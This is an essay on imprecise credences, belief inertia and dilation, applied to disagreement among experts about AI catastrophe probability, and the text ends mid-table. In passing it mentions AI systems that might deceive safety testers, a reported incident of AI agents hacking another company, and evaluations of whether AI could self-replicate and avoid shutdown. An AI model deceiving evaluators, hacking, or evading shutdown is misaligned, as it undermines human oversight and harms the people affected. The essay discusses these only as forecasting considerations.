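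A defender of ranges can draw a different lesson from the fair coin. Everyone agrees that if you know the coin is fair, your credence should be 50%. If accuracy can't explain why 50% is better than a range there, perhaps rationality requires something besides accuracy. This is close to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's position. In their example, you have tossed a coin many times and judged it fair, while someone else believes it is fair without having seen it. A theorist of imprecise probability might recommend 50% to you and the range from 0 to 100% to the other person, because your evidence is better. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also mention that the statistician Peter Walley gives contradictory expert testimony as a reason for imprecise beliefs, and that such reasons don't appeal to accuracy.

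Schoenfield's result is compatible with this position, since she claims only that an interest in accuracy can't explain a requirement to have ranges. But it means that a reader who adopts a range of 1% to 40% has to defend it by the evidential argument, that her credence should be no more definite than her evidence. She can't also argue that the range will bring her closer to the truth.

### Unsettled credences and unsettled values

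Levinstein denies that ranges conflict with accuracy in *Imprecise Epistemic Values and Imprecise Credences* (2019). He claims that the accuracy arguments fail if an imprecise credence is indeterminate, meaning there is no settled fact about which credence a person has. On that view, each way of settling the matter gives her one number with an ordinary Brier score, so the range needs no score of its own and doesn't compete with the numbers.

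Schoenfield finds it implausible that our evidence about a future election should fix a credence such as 0.63451, and she thinks it may be indeterminate what credence a person has or should have. She distinguishes this indeterminacy from having a definite attitude that is a set. Like Roberts's reply to Elga, her view doesn't help a reader who wants to give "1% to 40%" as a complete and definite answer, because on both views the range describes an unsettled number.

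Levinstein also explains why someone who cares only about truth might have unsettled beliefs. He follows William James, who distinguished the aim of believing truths from the aim of avoiding errors. Levinstein holds that there are many ways to value accuracy, that a rational person need not have settled on one, and that her beliefs may then be unsettled too.

The averaging rules give a rough idea of how this could affect the reader. She should adopt 17% if she wants the credence with the smallest average squared distance from the experts' estimates, or 8.3% if she prefers the measure that goes with geometric pooling. If she hasn't decided between the measures, her credence might be unsettled between those two values. That is much narrower than the experts' range of 1% to 40%, so indecision between the measures wouldn't justify adopting their whole range.

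Carr argues in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* that only some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule favour imprecision. This makes it hard to defend a range on grounds of accuracy, because one would also have to defend the measure and the rule that favour it.

If a range and a number are always equally accurate, accuracy gives nobody a reason to stay with either. The reader could move from a credence of 20.5% on Monday to 1% to 40% on Tuesday and back to 20.5% on Wednesday, without learning anything. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, regard this as a defect of the standard approaches. They propose an alternative, based on Horowitz's earlier work on educated guesses, on which moving arbitrarily from a precise state to an imprecise one is always irrational, but moving the other way can be rational. A reader with the range could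 then settle on 17% without new evidence. A reader at 17% would need a reason to widen her credence, and learning that experts disagree might be one.

### Grading people who report ranges

Forecasters' employers and clients have a more practical interest in scores, because they want honest reports. The Brier score can't get an honest report from someone with a range. Suppose the reader must submit one probability for the catastrophe and judges each number by its worst expected Brier score across her range. She will submit 40%, because its worst expected score is 0.24, compared with about 0.29 for 17%. Anyone who sees her submission will think she agrees with the most worried expert.

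*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) looks for a score that would reward forecasters for reporting their whole credal set. Its central claim is that forecasters can't resolve their indecision on their own without giving up the uncertainty that caused it, so the person using the forecast has to tell them how she would choose when members of the set disagree. Earlier work considered only users who guard against the worst case.

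The effect of a range depends on the user's attitude. A cautious user deciding whether to take a precaution cares about the 40% end, while a cautious user deciding whether to sell a promise that pays out if there is no catastrophe cares about the 1% end. A forecaster who doesn't know which decision her forecast will serve can give both users what they need with a range, but not with one number. This is a reason to publish a range even if her own credence should be sharp.

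Another argument for sharp credences is that people who forecast elections and wars with exact probabilities have good records on the Brier score, so exact probabilities seem to work. The forum post *Should you go with your best guess?* replies that this record doesn't settle how precise our credences should be, especially in new domains with different kinds of difficulties. A good score shows that a forecaster's numbers were close to the truth, but it doesn't compare them with the ranges she might have given instead. For AI catastrophe, there is no record of past cases on which to grade the numbers.

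## Can a range learn from new evidence?

Whether the reader's credence is a number or a range, it should change as she learns more. If it is a number, she multiplies her odds by a likelihood ratio. If it is a range, each member of her committee does the same with its own odds, and the results make up her new credence.

### Moving the whole range

Suppose new evidence turns up, and all three experts agree that it is three times as likely if the AI catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their odds then triple, from 1/99, 1/9 and 2/3 to 1/33, 1/3 and 2. Evidence that is three times as likely if the catastrophe isn't coming would divide their odds by three instead.

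| | First expert | Second expert | Third expert | Highest odds divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 1% | 10% | 40% | 66 |
| After evidence for the catastrophe | 2.9% | 25% | 66.7% | 66 |
| After evidence against it | 0.3% | 3.6% | 18.2% | 66 |

The range grows from 39 percentage points to about 64 in one case and shrinks to about 18 in the other, but the highest odds are always 66 times the lowest. Multiplying odds by three adds a fixed amount to their logarithm, the log-odds, so every member of the range moves equally far on that scale and the width stays the same. Evidence that the experts interpret in the same way therefore changes their probabilities without bringing their log-odds closer together.

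If enough of this evidence arrives, the disagreement matters less. After five independent pieces, each three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, the range is about 71% to 99.4%, and the committee would vote the same way on most precautions.

The experts may also read the evidence differently. If the expert at 40% thinks the evidence is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, while the expert at 1% thinks the evidence is irrelevant, the range becomes 1% to 67%.

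A plain credal set also has no way to give more weight to the experts who predicted the evidence better. The warning sign that raised the sharp reader's probability from 17% to about 29% leaves the range at 1% to 40%, because the expert who predicted the sign badly still counts as much as before.

### Ranges that never narrow

Some credal sets stay just as wide even after overwhelming evidence. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it back at least to Levi (1980). Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* adapts an example from Joyce. You have no evidence about a coin's bias, so on Joyce's view your credence in heads runs from 0 to 1. You then toss the coin 1,000 times and get 500 heads. Most people would now be confident that the coin is close to fair, but your credence that the next toss will land heads still runs from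 0 to 1.

Each member of the set moves towards 50%, but some move very little. Many members update as if adding the real tosses to a count of imaginary ones. A member that starts with 99,000 imaginary heads and 1,000 imaginary tails has a credence of 99% in heads before the experiment and 98.5% after it. However many times you toss the coin, the set contains members with enough imaginary tosses to outweigh the real ones.

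Joyce mentions, but doesn't endorse, a possible solution that requires every member to start between two limits, say 10% and 90%, and to give some probability to every interval of possible biases. Vallinder proves that this doesn't work. A member with 78,000 imaginary tosses, 69,810 of them heads, satisfies both conditions, but it starts at 89.5% and falls only to 89% after your experiment. There is a member like this for every value between the limits and for any number of tosses, so your range never becomes narrower than 10% to 90%.

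Vallinder adds that learning would be possible if the ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails had a limit, such as nine to one in either direction. This seems to be a mistake, at least in the paper's penultimate draft. The stubborn member just described has a ratio of about 8.5 to 1, yet it stays at 89%. Limiting the total number of imaginary tosses does allow learning. If no member starts with more than ten, your range begins as nearly everything from 0 to 1 and narrows to 49.5% to 50.5% after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. This fits Walley's remark, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that starting sets close to complete ignorance can lead to reasonable conclusions.

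### Does inertia spread to everything?

Joyce accepts inertia in the coin case. He thinks "a prerequisite for learning is to have prior views" about what the data would show, and someone who knows nothing about the coin has no such views. This might be a reasonable answer if the problem arose only for mysterious coins.

Vallinder argues that on Joyce's principles, belief inertia arises almost everywhere. If a person's credal set before she has any evidence must contain every probability function that her evidence doesn't exclude, very little can be left out. A few rules, such as the Principal Principle, do constrain the set. But they determine only what to believe on learning something else, for instance that a coin's chance of heads is 30%, and not how likely the coin is to have that chance. So the starting range for every proposition that could be either true or false is 0 to 1.

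She could narrow a range by learning the chance of an event, but she would have to establish that chance from observations, and the coin example shows that observations don't help. She also couldn't infer the chance from a coin's symmetrical shape, because she would first have to be confident in the physical theories that make other factors irrelevant, and her credence in those theories also starts as the full range from 0 to 1.

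Deferring to experts doesn't help either. If an expert's precise credence goes beyond her evidence, anyone who defers to her makes the same mistake. The person's credence that somebody is an expert also runs from 0 to 1. Vallinder concludes that such a person will have a credence of 0 to 1 in every proposition unless her evidence logically settles it. The reader of the three estimates could not even use them to narrow the range to between 1% and 40%.

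Most solutions to this problem weaken the evidential argument for ranges. Susanna Rinard concludes that complete ignorance is never a legitimate starting point. Another solution lets people start with any set of probability functions compatible with the evidence, rather than requiring them to include every compatible function. But then the choice is partly subjective, and Vallinder points out that defenders of sharp credences can also allow a subjective choice of a single number.

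Another possibility is to change the learning rule to a threshold rule, under which a member leaves the committee if it gave too low a probability to something that then happened. With a threshold of 10%, the expert who gave the warning sign 5% would leave, and the reader's range would become 10% to 40%. Vallinder objects that the result can depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose a member gives one finding a probability of 5%, another 20%, and both together 4%. The member leaves if the 5% finding comes first. If the 20% finding comes first, the member stays, and its probability for the other finding becomes 4/20, or 20%, so it stays again. The rule can also leave nobody on the committee, because every member gives a low probability to sufficiently detailed evidence.

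One could instead attach weights to the members and let the weights change with the evidence. Vallinder finds this promising, though Carr's objection to weighted sets would apply.

Philosophers still disagree about how serious a problem inertia is. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that it is no problem for a large class of imprecise credences. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that inertia has a further bad consequence, which is that a person's beliefs could depend on whether she thought of a new possibility before or after she got the evidence. Elkin, who recommends ranges for disagreeing peers, concedes in the same thesis that ranges have shortcomings in inductive reasoning.

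### Why a few experts' estimates are less exposed

Inertia depends on members that are arbitrarily close to certainty or that respond arbitrarily little to evidence. The reader's set, taken from three experts, has neither as long as each expert would change her mind. If all three agree that some evidence is a thousand times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not, the range moves from 1–40% to about 91–99.9%.

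The reader's range can change with new evidence because she borrows the experts' prior views about what that evidence would mean, along with their estimates. Joyce says a person needs such views in order to learn. But if the expert at 1% regards every possible warning sign as irrelevant, the lower end of her range will stay at 1%, and an expert who said 0% would stay there for good.

Belief inertia is therefore a weak objection to a range that represents disagreement, and a much stronger one to a range that represents everything the evidence leaves open. This is a problem for a reader who combines the two arguments by saying that conflicting estimates show the evidence supports no particular number. She has to explain why her range stops at 40%, since the evidence presumably doesn't exclude 45% either. Elkin and Wheeler have an answer, as does Weber, because they take the limits from the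 peers' opinions. Joyce has no answer unless he can show that the evidence itself excludes the numbers outside the range.

### A coin that becomes less predictable

A range can also widen when a person gets new evidence, whatever the evidence turns out to be. This is called dilation, and Roger White made it prominent in philosophy in 2010 with an example about a coin. In a version with disagreeing experts, one says the probability that a certain painting is a forgery is 10%, and the other says 90%. You have no opinion of your own and adopt the range 10% to 90%. A friend who knows the truth takes a fair coin and writes the true answer, "forgery" or "genuine", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She paints over the heads and tails markings so that you can see only the words, and tosses the coin.

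Before you look, your credence in heads is exactly 50%, because you know the coin is fair. Suppose it lands with "forgery" facing up. If the painting is a forgery, that word is on the heads side, so the coin landed heads. If the painting is genuine, the coin landed tails. Each member of your committee must now give heads the same probability as forgery, so your credence in heads runs from 10% to 90%. If "genuine" had landed facing up, each member would give heads the same probability as the painting being genuine, and your range would again be 10% to 90%.

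White thinks this is irrational for two reasons. Seeing the word seems to give you no evidence about whether the coin landed heads, since you have no idea whether the word is true. You also knew beforehand that you would end up at 10% to 90%. Under the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, your credence now should match the credence you expect to have after learning more. So you should already have had a credence of 10% to 90% in heads, even though you knew the coin was fair.

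### Is the toss really irrelevant?

Joyce rejects the claim that the toss is irrelevant, replying that it is "highly evidentially relevant" even when you are entirely ignorant about the other question (quoted in Pedersen and Wheeler, *Demystifying Dilation*). For example, someone with a sharp credence of 30% in forgery will have a credence of 30% in heads if she sees "forgery" and 70% if she sees "genuine". The word is irrelevant to heads only for someone whose credence in forgery is exactly 50%. The two members of your committee agree that the word is relevant but disagree about whether it makes heads more or less likely.

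The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this with a group of people who have different sharp credences. Everyone in the group starts at 50% for heads, sees the same word and draws a correct conclusion from her own view of the painting. They then disagree about the coin, though nobody has reasoned badly. If a person's beliefs can conflict the way a group's can, her range should widen in the same way.

The same comparison helps with Reflection. The member at 90% for forgery expects to have a credence of 90% in heads if the coin shows "forgery" and 10% if it shows "genuine". It thinks these equally likely, so its expected credence is 50%, which is what it has now. The other member satisfies the principle in the same way. The range for heads is the same after either word, but your beliefs are different, because the member that favours heads after one word favours tails after the other. But Topey argues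 in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account together with Reflection can lead to inconsistent beliefs. On this view, a defender of ranges must either find a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept that the credences in White's case are precise.

Some of the strangeness would arise even without ranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Hart and Titelbaum's suggestion that the case surprises people because you learn that two claims are either both true or both false, which is confusing even for people with sharp credences. For example, suppose you give two independent claims probabilities of 30% and 20%, then learn that they are either both true or both false. Few people would guess that your credence in each drops to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.56), or about 10%.

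Pedersen and Wheeler explain that dilation occurs only when your credal set allows for a connection between the evidence and the event you are judging. Suppose you toss a fair coin twice, but the second result may depend on the first in some unknown way, from always matching it to always differing from it. Your credence that the first toss landed heads is 50%, but once you learn the second result, it ranges from 0% to 100%. If you knew that the tosses were independent, it would stay at 50%.

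Pedersen and Wheeler think Joyce and White are each half right about the painted coin. They agree with Joyce that the word and the coin are connected, but claim that a consistent model can also respect White's view that the word shouldn't change your estimate of heads. They don't insist that it is the correct model. You can't adopt it by conditioning the two experts' probability functions in the ordinary way, because a function that stays at 50% for heads after either word must also give forgery a probability of 50%, and neither expert does. To avoid dilation, you would have to change the experts' opinions or the rule for learning.

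### When experts agree until the result comes in

Disagreement among experts can also produce dilation. Suppose two experts both give an AI catastrophe a probability of 10%, and a company is about to run a safety test on a new system. One expert would lower that probability if the system passed, but the other would raise it, suspecting that only a system able to deceive its testers would pass.

| | Probability of a pass | Catastrophe if the system passes | Catastrophe if it fails |
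|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2/3 | 5% | 20% |
| Second expert | 1/3 | 20% | 5% |
| Average of the two experts' functions | 1/2 | 10% | 10% |

A reader who adopts both experts' functions has a credence of exactly 10% before the test and 5% to 20% after it, whatever the result. Her range widens because the experts already disagreed about the test, and the result turned that into a disagreement about the catastrophe. The widening looks paradoxical if one considers only her credence in the catastrophe, but it correctly represents the experts' new disagreement. Dilation is therefore a minor objection to a range that represents disagreement, unless one insists that Reflection must hold for the range as a whole.

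Dilation does make the width of a range harder to interpret, since the reader's range is wider after the test even though she knows more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Walley tentatively suggested that a range's width measures how much evidence a person has, but this also fails when two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other. So a wide range for p(doom) doesn't show that there is little evidence, since the experts may have a lot of conflicting evidence. Dilation can also give a cautious person a reason to pay to avoid information, as in the urn example.

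### What the sharp reader gains

The sharp reader who averages the experts' functions has none of these problems. Evidence that is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming moves her from 17% to 38%, and evidence that is three times as likely if it isn't coming moves her from 17% to 6.4%. The safety test leaves her at 10%, but she can still remember that the experts read its result in opposite ways.

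Vallinder notes a further advantage of sharp credences in the coin case. Any single credence function that treats prior opinion as a number of imaginary tosses will eventually get close to the coin's true bias, though a stubborn one may take an extremely long time. Defenders of sharp credences may have trouble explaining why it is irrational to start with a very stubborn function. But they only allow a person to have such a function, and often don't even allow that, while Joyce's principle requires her to include it in her set.

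Sharp credences also raise a problem about learning, which Weatherson (2015) takes from Gordon Belot in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*. For some problems, no method of forming beliefs seems likely to reach the right answer, but a person with sharp credences must be certain in advance that she will reach it. Weatherson argues that this objection doesn't straightforwardly apply to people with imprecise credences, and he counts this as a reason to prefer ranges.

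The sharp reader's starting number also still matters. A reader who takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds starts at 8.3% instead of 17%. After the first piece of evidence for the catastrophe, the two readers are at 21% and 38%, further apart in percentage points than before. After five pieces, they are at about 96% and 98%, and the difference hardly affects what they should do. The experts' differences fade too, but more slowly, because their odds start 66 times apart, while the two readers' odds start only about 2.3 times apart.

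## Does the argument for a range apply to expert p(doom)?

The experts at 1%, 10% and 40% are fictional, but real AI researchers disagree about as widely. AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, collected answers for its latest survey of researchers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median researcher gave a 10% probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3%. The fictional experts have the same median and a mean of 17%.

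Hanania adds in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, with some as high as 100%. He would usually trust an expert consensus, but he finds none here and asks what a non-expert should do with these numbers.

Many of the arguments for a range are about peers who answer the same question from the same evidence. Whether these arguments apply to Hanania's non-expert depends on how closely AI experts resemble such peers, and on whether someone outside a dispute can use an argument meant for the people in it.

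### Are the experts answering the same question?

AI Impacts' question has no deadline and covers outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a narrower question, which the institute put to a panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events over short periods. The median expert gave a 5% chance of this happening by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 2.4%, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article.

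Individual researchers have also given figures for extinction itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives estimates from two others, one of them second-hand.

| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | None | 10% (median) |
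| Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 5% (median) |
| Superforecasters, mid-2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.4% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | Not specified | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

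One person could give several of these answers without contradiction. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the campaign site for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2023 he put the probability that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%, and the probability that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in the same period at 46%. An AI takeover that left most people alive would count towards the second figure but not the first.

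The word "catastrophe" can also cover much milder events. The University of Queensland (2026) describes a study of 272 experts in which a catastrophe meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The experts thought that 18 of 24 types of AI risk were each more than 10% likely to cause one within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. A newspaper reader could easily mistake this for a p(doom) above 10%.

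Experts who agree on how dangerous AI would be at a given speed of progress may still disagree about how fast it will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability of catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. The median expert answered 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. Suppose two people accept both figures and, for simplicity, treat slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 90%, their estimates are 2.8% and 9.2%. By 2030 both will know how fast AI has progressed, so they will largely agree.

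Some forecasters also allow for people responding to the danger. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that optimistic forecasts probably include the possibility that governments ban or restrict AI, while Williams gives his 70% on the assumption that they don't. So a low estimate isn't necessarily a reason to oppose regulation, since the forecaster may expect regulation.

These differences in definitions and deadlines don't explain the whole spread, though. If everyone dies within ten years, more than 10% of people die in some five-year period, so Hubinger must give the panel's milder outcome a probability above 10% by 2036. The median expert on the panel gives it only 2% by 2050.

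### Do they have the same evidence and skill?

The people who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 didn't know what would happen in the next two years. For example, the Los Angeles Times mentions that in the summer of 2026 about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company. Hubinger gave his estimate after this. Two people aren't peers if only one of them has seen the news, and the reader should ask what the less informed one would say now.

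Opinion may have changed a good deal since then. When AI Impacts asked a similar group the same question in 2023, the median was 5%, half the later figure (Grace, Stewart and colleagues 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In the December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said slower AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% said faster development would. In a newer survey, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The questions and samples differ, so opinion may have changed less than these numbers suggest.

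Even experts who answer on the same day may have different evidence. AI Impacts surveys people who publish at academic venues, and Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which publish less there than they used to. Those researchers may have seen tests of unreleased systems. They may also have worked with like-minded colleagues for years, which could distort their judgement.

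Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Superforecasters have track records, but only for forecasts over months or a few years, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100. A reader who wants to weight the experts by their records therefore has to guess whether knowledge of AI or general forecasting skill matters more for this question. Her guess would change her estimate, since the panel's median expert gives twice the probability that its median superforecaster does.

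There is also reason to doubt that every answer was carefully considered. In the December 2024 survey, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart. The public's answers can vary even more. In one survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% under one wording and about one in 15 million under another, which asked for odds and gave different example probabilities.

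Philosophers who write about peer disagreement assume that each peer has thought carefully and arrived at a credence, but a researcher who entered 10% on a survey may not have. An interviewer once put his own p(doom) between 10% and 90% and said he hadn't spent much time trying to pin it down, and Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed. A range like this may be only a rough report of a credence that would become sharper with more thought.

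The spread also doesn't show how unsure each expert is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the total variation in forecasts across all questions, and the uncertainty of individual experts accounts for the other half (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). When the question is a date or an amount, a reader who looks only at each expert's best guess misses that second half. A p(doom) already includes the expert's uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen, but it doesn't show how easily new evidence would change the estimate.

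### Does the disagreement survive discussion?

If experts disagreed only because they had misunderstood the question or read different papers, discussion should bring their estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a collaboration between 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI, and published the results in 2024. The concerned group were experts in relevant fields, and the sceptical group were mainly superforecasters. Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than a million people were alive or there was almost no world economy.

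The concerned group gave this a 20% chance, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

The participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one. Levi's advice to begin a joint inquiry from a shared range assumes that the inquiry can make progress, and the participants didn't expect much before 2030.

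Although the two groups disagreed greatly about whether AI would destroy humanity this century, they had similar expectations of serious harm in the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, a major fall in population and very low wellbeing.

The institute chose participants who disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't tell us how far apart informed people typically are. The medians on its 2026 panel differ by a factor of only two. But the collaboration shows that some disagreements about AI remain after both sides agree on a definition and explain their reasons.

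What follows from this is less clear. Weber would say that the participants should have become agnostic. Kelly would say that whichever side had read the evidence correctly was entitled to stay close to its own view. A permissivist could say that the participants started with different but reasonable assumptions and heard no reason to abandon them.

Or they may simply have behaved as experts usually do. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of how 3,367 people, including climate scientists, climate policy experts and astrophysicists who study cosmic rays, respond to disagreement. Only the astrophysicists were inclined to become less confident when equally informed people disagreed with them. They were also the most willing to say that two well-informed experts could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data,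 which Beebe and colleagues connect with the gaps and uncertainty in the astrophysicists' data. Many climate scientists also resist changing their minds, even though their evidence is much better than the evidence about AI, so stubborn disagreement isn't a reliable sign that the evidence is too unspecific to support a single probability.

### Who ends up in the spread?

In 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 survey invitations and received 2,052 responses, about one for every ten invitations. It analysed 1,580 of the responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. Among those who answered one of its three versions of the extinction question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. The true share would be about 4% if everyone else who was invited would have said less than 10%, and about 96% if they would all have said 10% or more. Both extremes are very unlikely, but we can't rule them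 out from the responses alone.

People disagree about the direction of the bias. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the previous survey, suspects that researchers who don't worry about AI are less likely to open a survey about its future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions the opposite possibility, that such surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the method's robustness.

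Self-selection can have a large effect. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who attended a discussion of AI risk at Harvard University gave a mean probability of 50.5% before it began. Researchers had given a mean of 16.2% on a very similar question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The audience's concern about AI may not be the only reason for the gap, since the event's organisers had added a word to the question and more than two years had passed.

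The choice of experts matters more to someone who adopts a range than to someone who averages, since a single extreme answer can set one end of the range. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The middle 90% of forecasts for extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37%, even without the seven people who answered exactly zero.

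If the reader's range included every answer in AI Impacts' latest survey, it would be close to 0% to 100%, which tells her almost nothing and would be very hard to narrow. She could instead use the middle half of the answers, which run from 1% to 25%, but neither Weber nor Elkin and Wheeler give a rule for ignoring the outer half. If she leaves out an expert at 60% because few others agree, she has begun to weight the experts, which a range seemed to let her avoid.

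A narrow spread can be misleading too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. That spread is much narrower than the one among human experts, but the models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk because their answers probably echo the published surveys and other material in their training data. So a reader can't tell how much the evidence leaves open from how much the available sources disagree.

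### Does the argument reach an outsider?

Weber's argument for spreading the difference starts with someone who has judged the evidence for herself and learns from a peer that her credence was never rational. Someone who had no opinion before reading a survey has no judgement to withdraw. She is more like the history professor looking up the year of Caesar's death, except that she has found three reference books with three different answers.

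Even if she had already formed a credence of 10% by trusting one expert, learning about the others wouldn't show that she had been irrational, because she had reasonably relied on the only testimony she had. Weber thinks conditioning can handle ordinary evidence like this, so his reason for rejecting it in other cases doesn't apply to her.

One could restate his argument to be about the experts. If the evidence supports a single number, at least two of them must have misjudged it. But then the argument no longer depends on anything specific to disagreement between peers, and Carr's reply about uncertainty over what the evidence supports applies to it.

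Weber's argument may still apply to the experts themselves. If all three regarded each other as peers and followed his advice, they would each adopt a range of 1% to 40%, and the reader could adopt it by agreeing with them. But they haven't, so a reader who adopts the range is correcting the experts' views for them and ends up with a credence that none of them has. The same is true of a reader who settles on 17%, so this isn't a reason to prefer the average.

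Elkin and Wheeler's argument from prices also starts with the disagreeing forecasters, who each have a price to adjust. The outsider has no price of her own. She could adopt the experts' lowest buying price and highest selling price, but she would need a reason to treat these as hers.

Elga's equal weight view transfers more easily, because he states it for advisors as well as peers. But it is hard to apply, because the reader would have to estimate how often researchers who see no danger skip surveys, how much the wording affected the replies, and how much the experts learned from each other.

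This difficulty supports the evidential argument for ranges, which applies to insiders and outsiders alike because it depends only on how specific a person's total evidence is. An outsider's evidence about p(doom) consists largely of answers that an unrepresentative group gave to different questions, and some of those answers would have changed if the wording had. This is a better reason to think her evidence is unspecific than expert disagreement alone, and it would still hold if every researcher in the survey had said 10%.

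Outsiders may also misjudge how much experts disagree. In the study by Beebe and colleagues, students and university alumni thought climate scientists disagreed more than the scientists themselves thought, and were more inclined to blame the disagreement on financial incentives. Something similar could happen with AI if people learn about p(doom) mainly from the news, where an estimate of 70% is more likely to appear than one of 2%.

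### Is any of these probabilities reliable?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, went further in 2024, arguing that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They think a trustworthy probability has to come from data on similar past events, a well-tested theory, or forecasters with a good record on questions of this kind. There are no past cases of human extinction by AI and no well-tested theory of it. A good record on elections doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a risk of one in a hundred from a risk of one in a thousand.

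Even a long record on rare events would do little to show how accurate a forecaster is. Suppose she gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a probability of 1%, and none of them happens. There was a 37% chance of this result if she was right, and a 90% chance if the true probability of each was only 0.1%. The result therefore favours the lower figure by only about two and a half to one, which is weak evidence that she exaggerates risks by a factor of ten.

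One answer is that Narayanan and Kapoor mostly object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of a number that reasonable people can reject. Someone who is only forming her own opinion restricts nobody's freedom, though she would have to take their objection seriously if she wanted to base a law on her p(doom).

She also can't avoid the question by having no opinion. If a precaution is worth taking only when the probability is above 15%, and she turns it down because the estimates are unreliable, she does what someone with a credence below 15% would do. It isn't obvious why distrusting all the estimates should lead her to act as if the low ones were right.

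Some judgements about AI risk don't depend on a particular probability. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves less time to adapt. Extinction is also certainly no more likely than an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. A credal set can represent these comparisons while allowing a wide range of probabilities. But if the reader concluded that nothing constrains her credence and adopted a range of 0 to 1, belief inertia would prevent her from learning from any warning sign.

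According to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" and that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He seems to accept that we need an answer despite the doubt. Both a permissivist with a sharp credence and someone whose range includes 10% could say the same.

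### A step worth taking only above 15%

Suppose the reader is considering a precaution that costs 15 units and would prevent a loss of 100 units if the catastrophe happened. She should take it if her probability is above 15%. The fictional experts and the real survey give her similar advice:

| How she uses the estimates | Three experts | December 2024 survey | Take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
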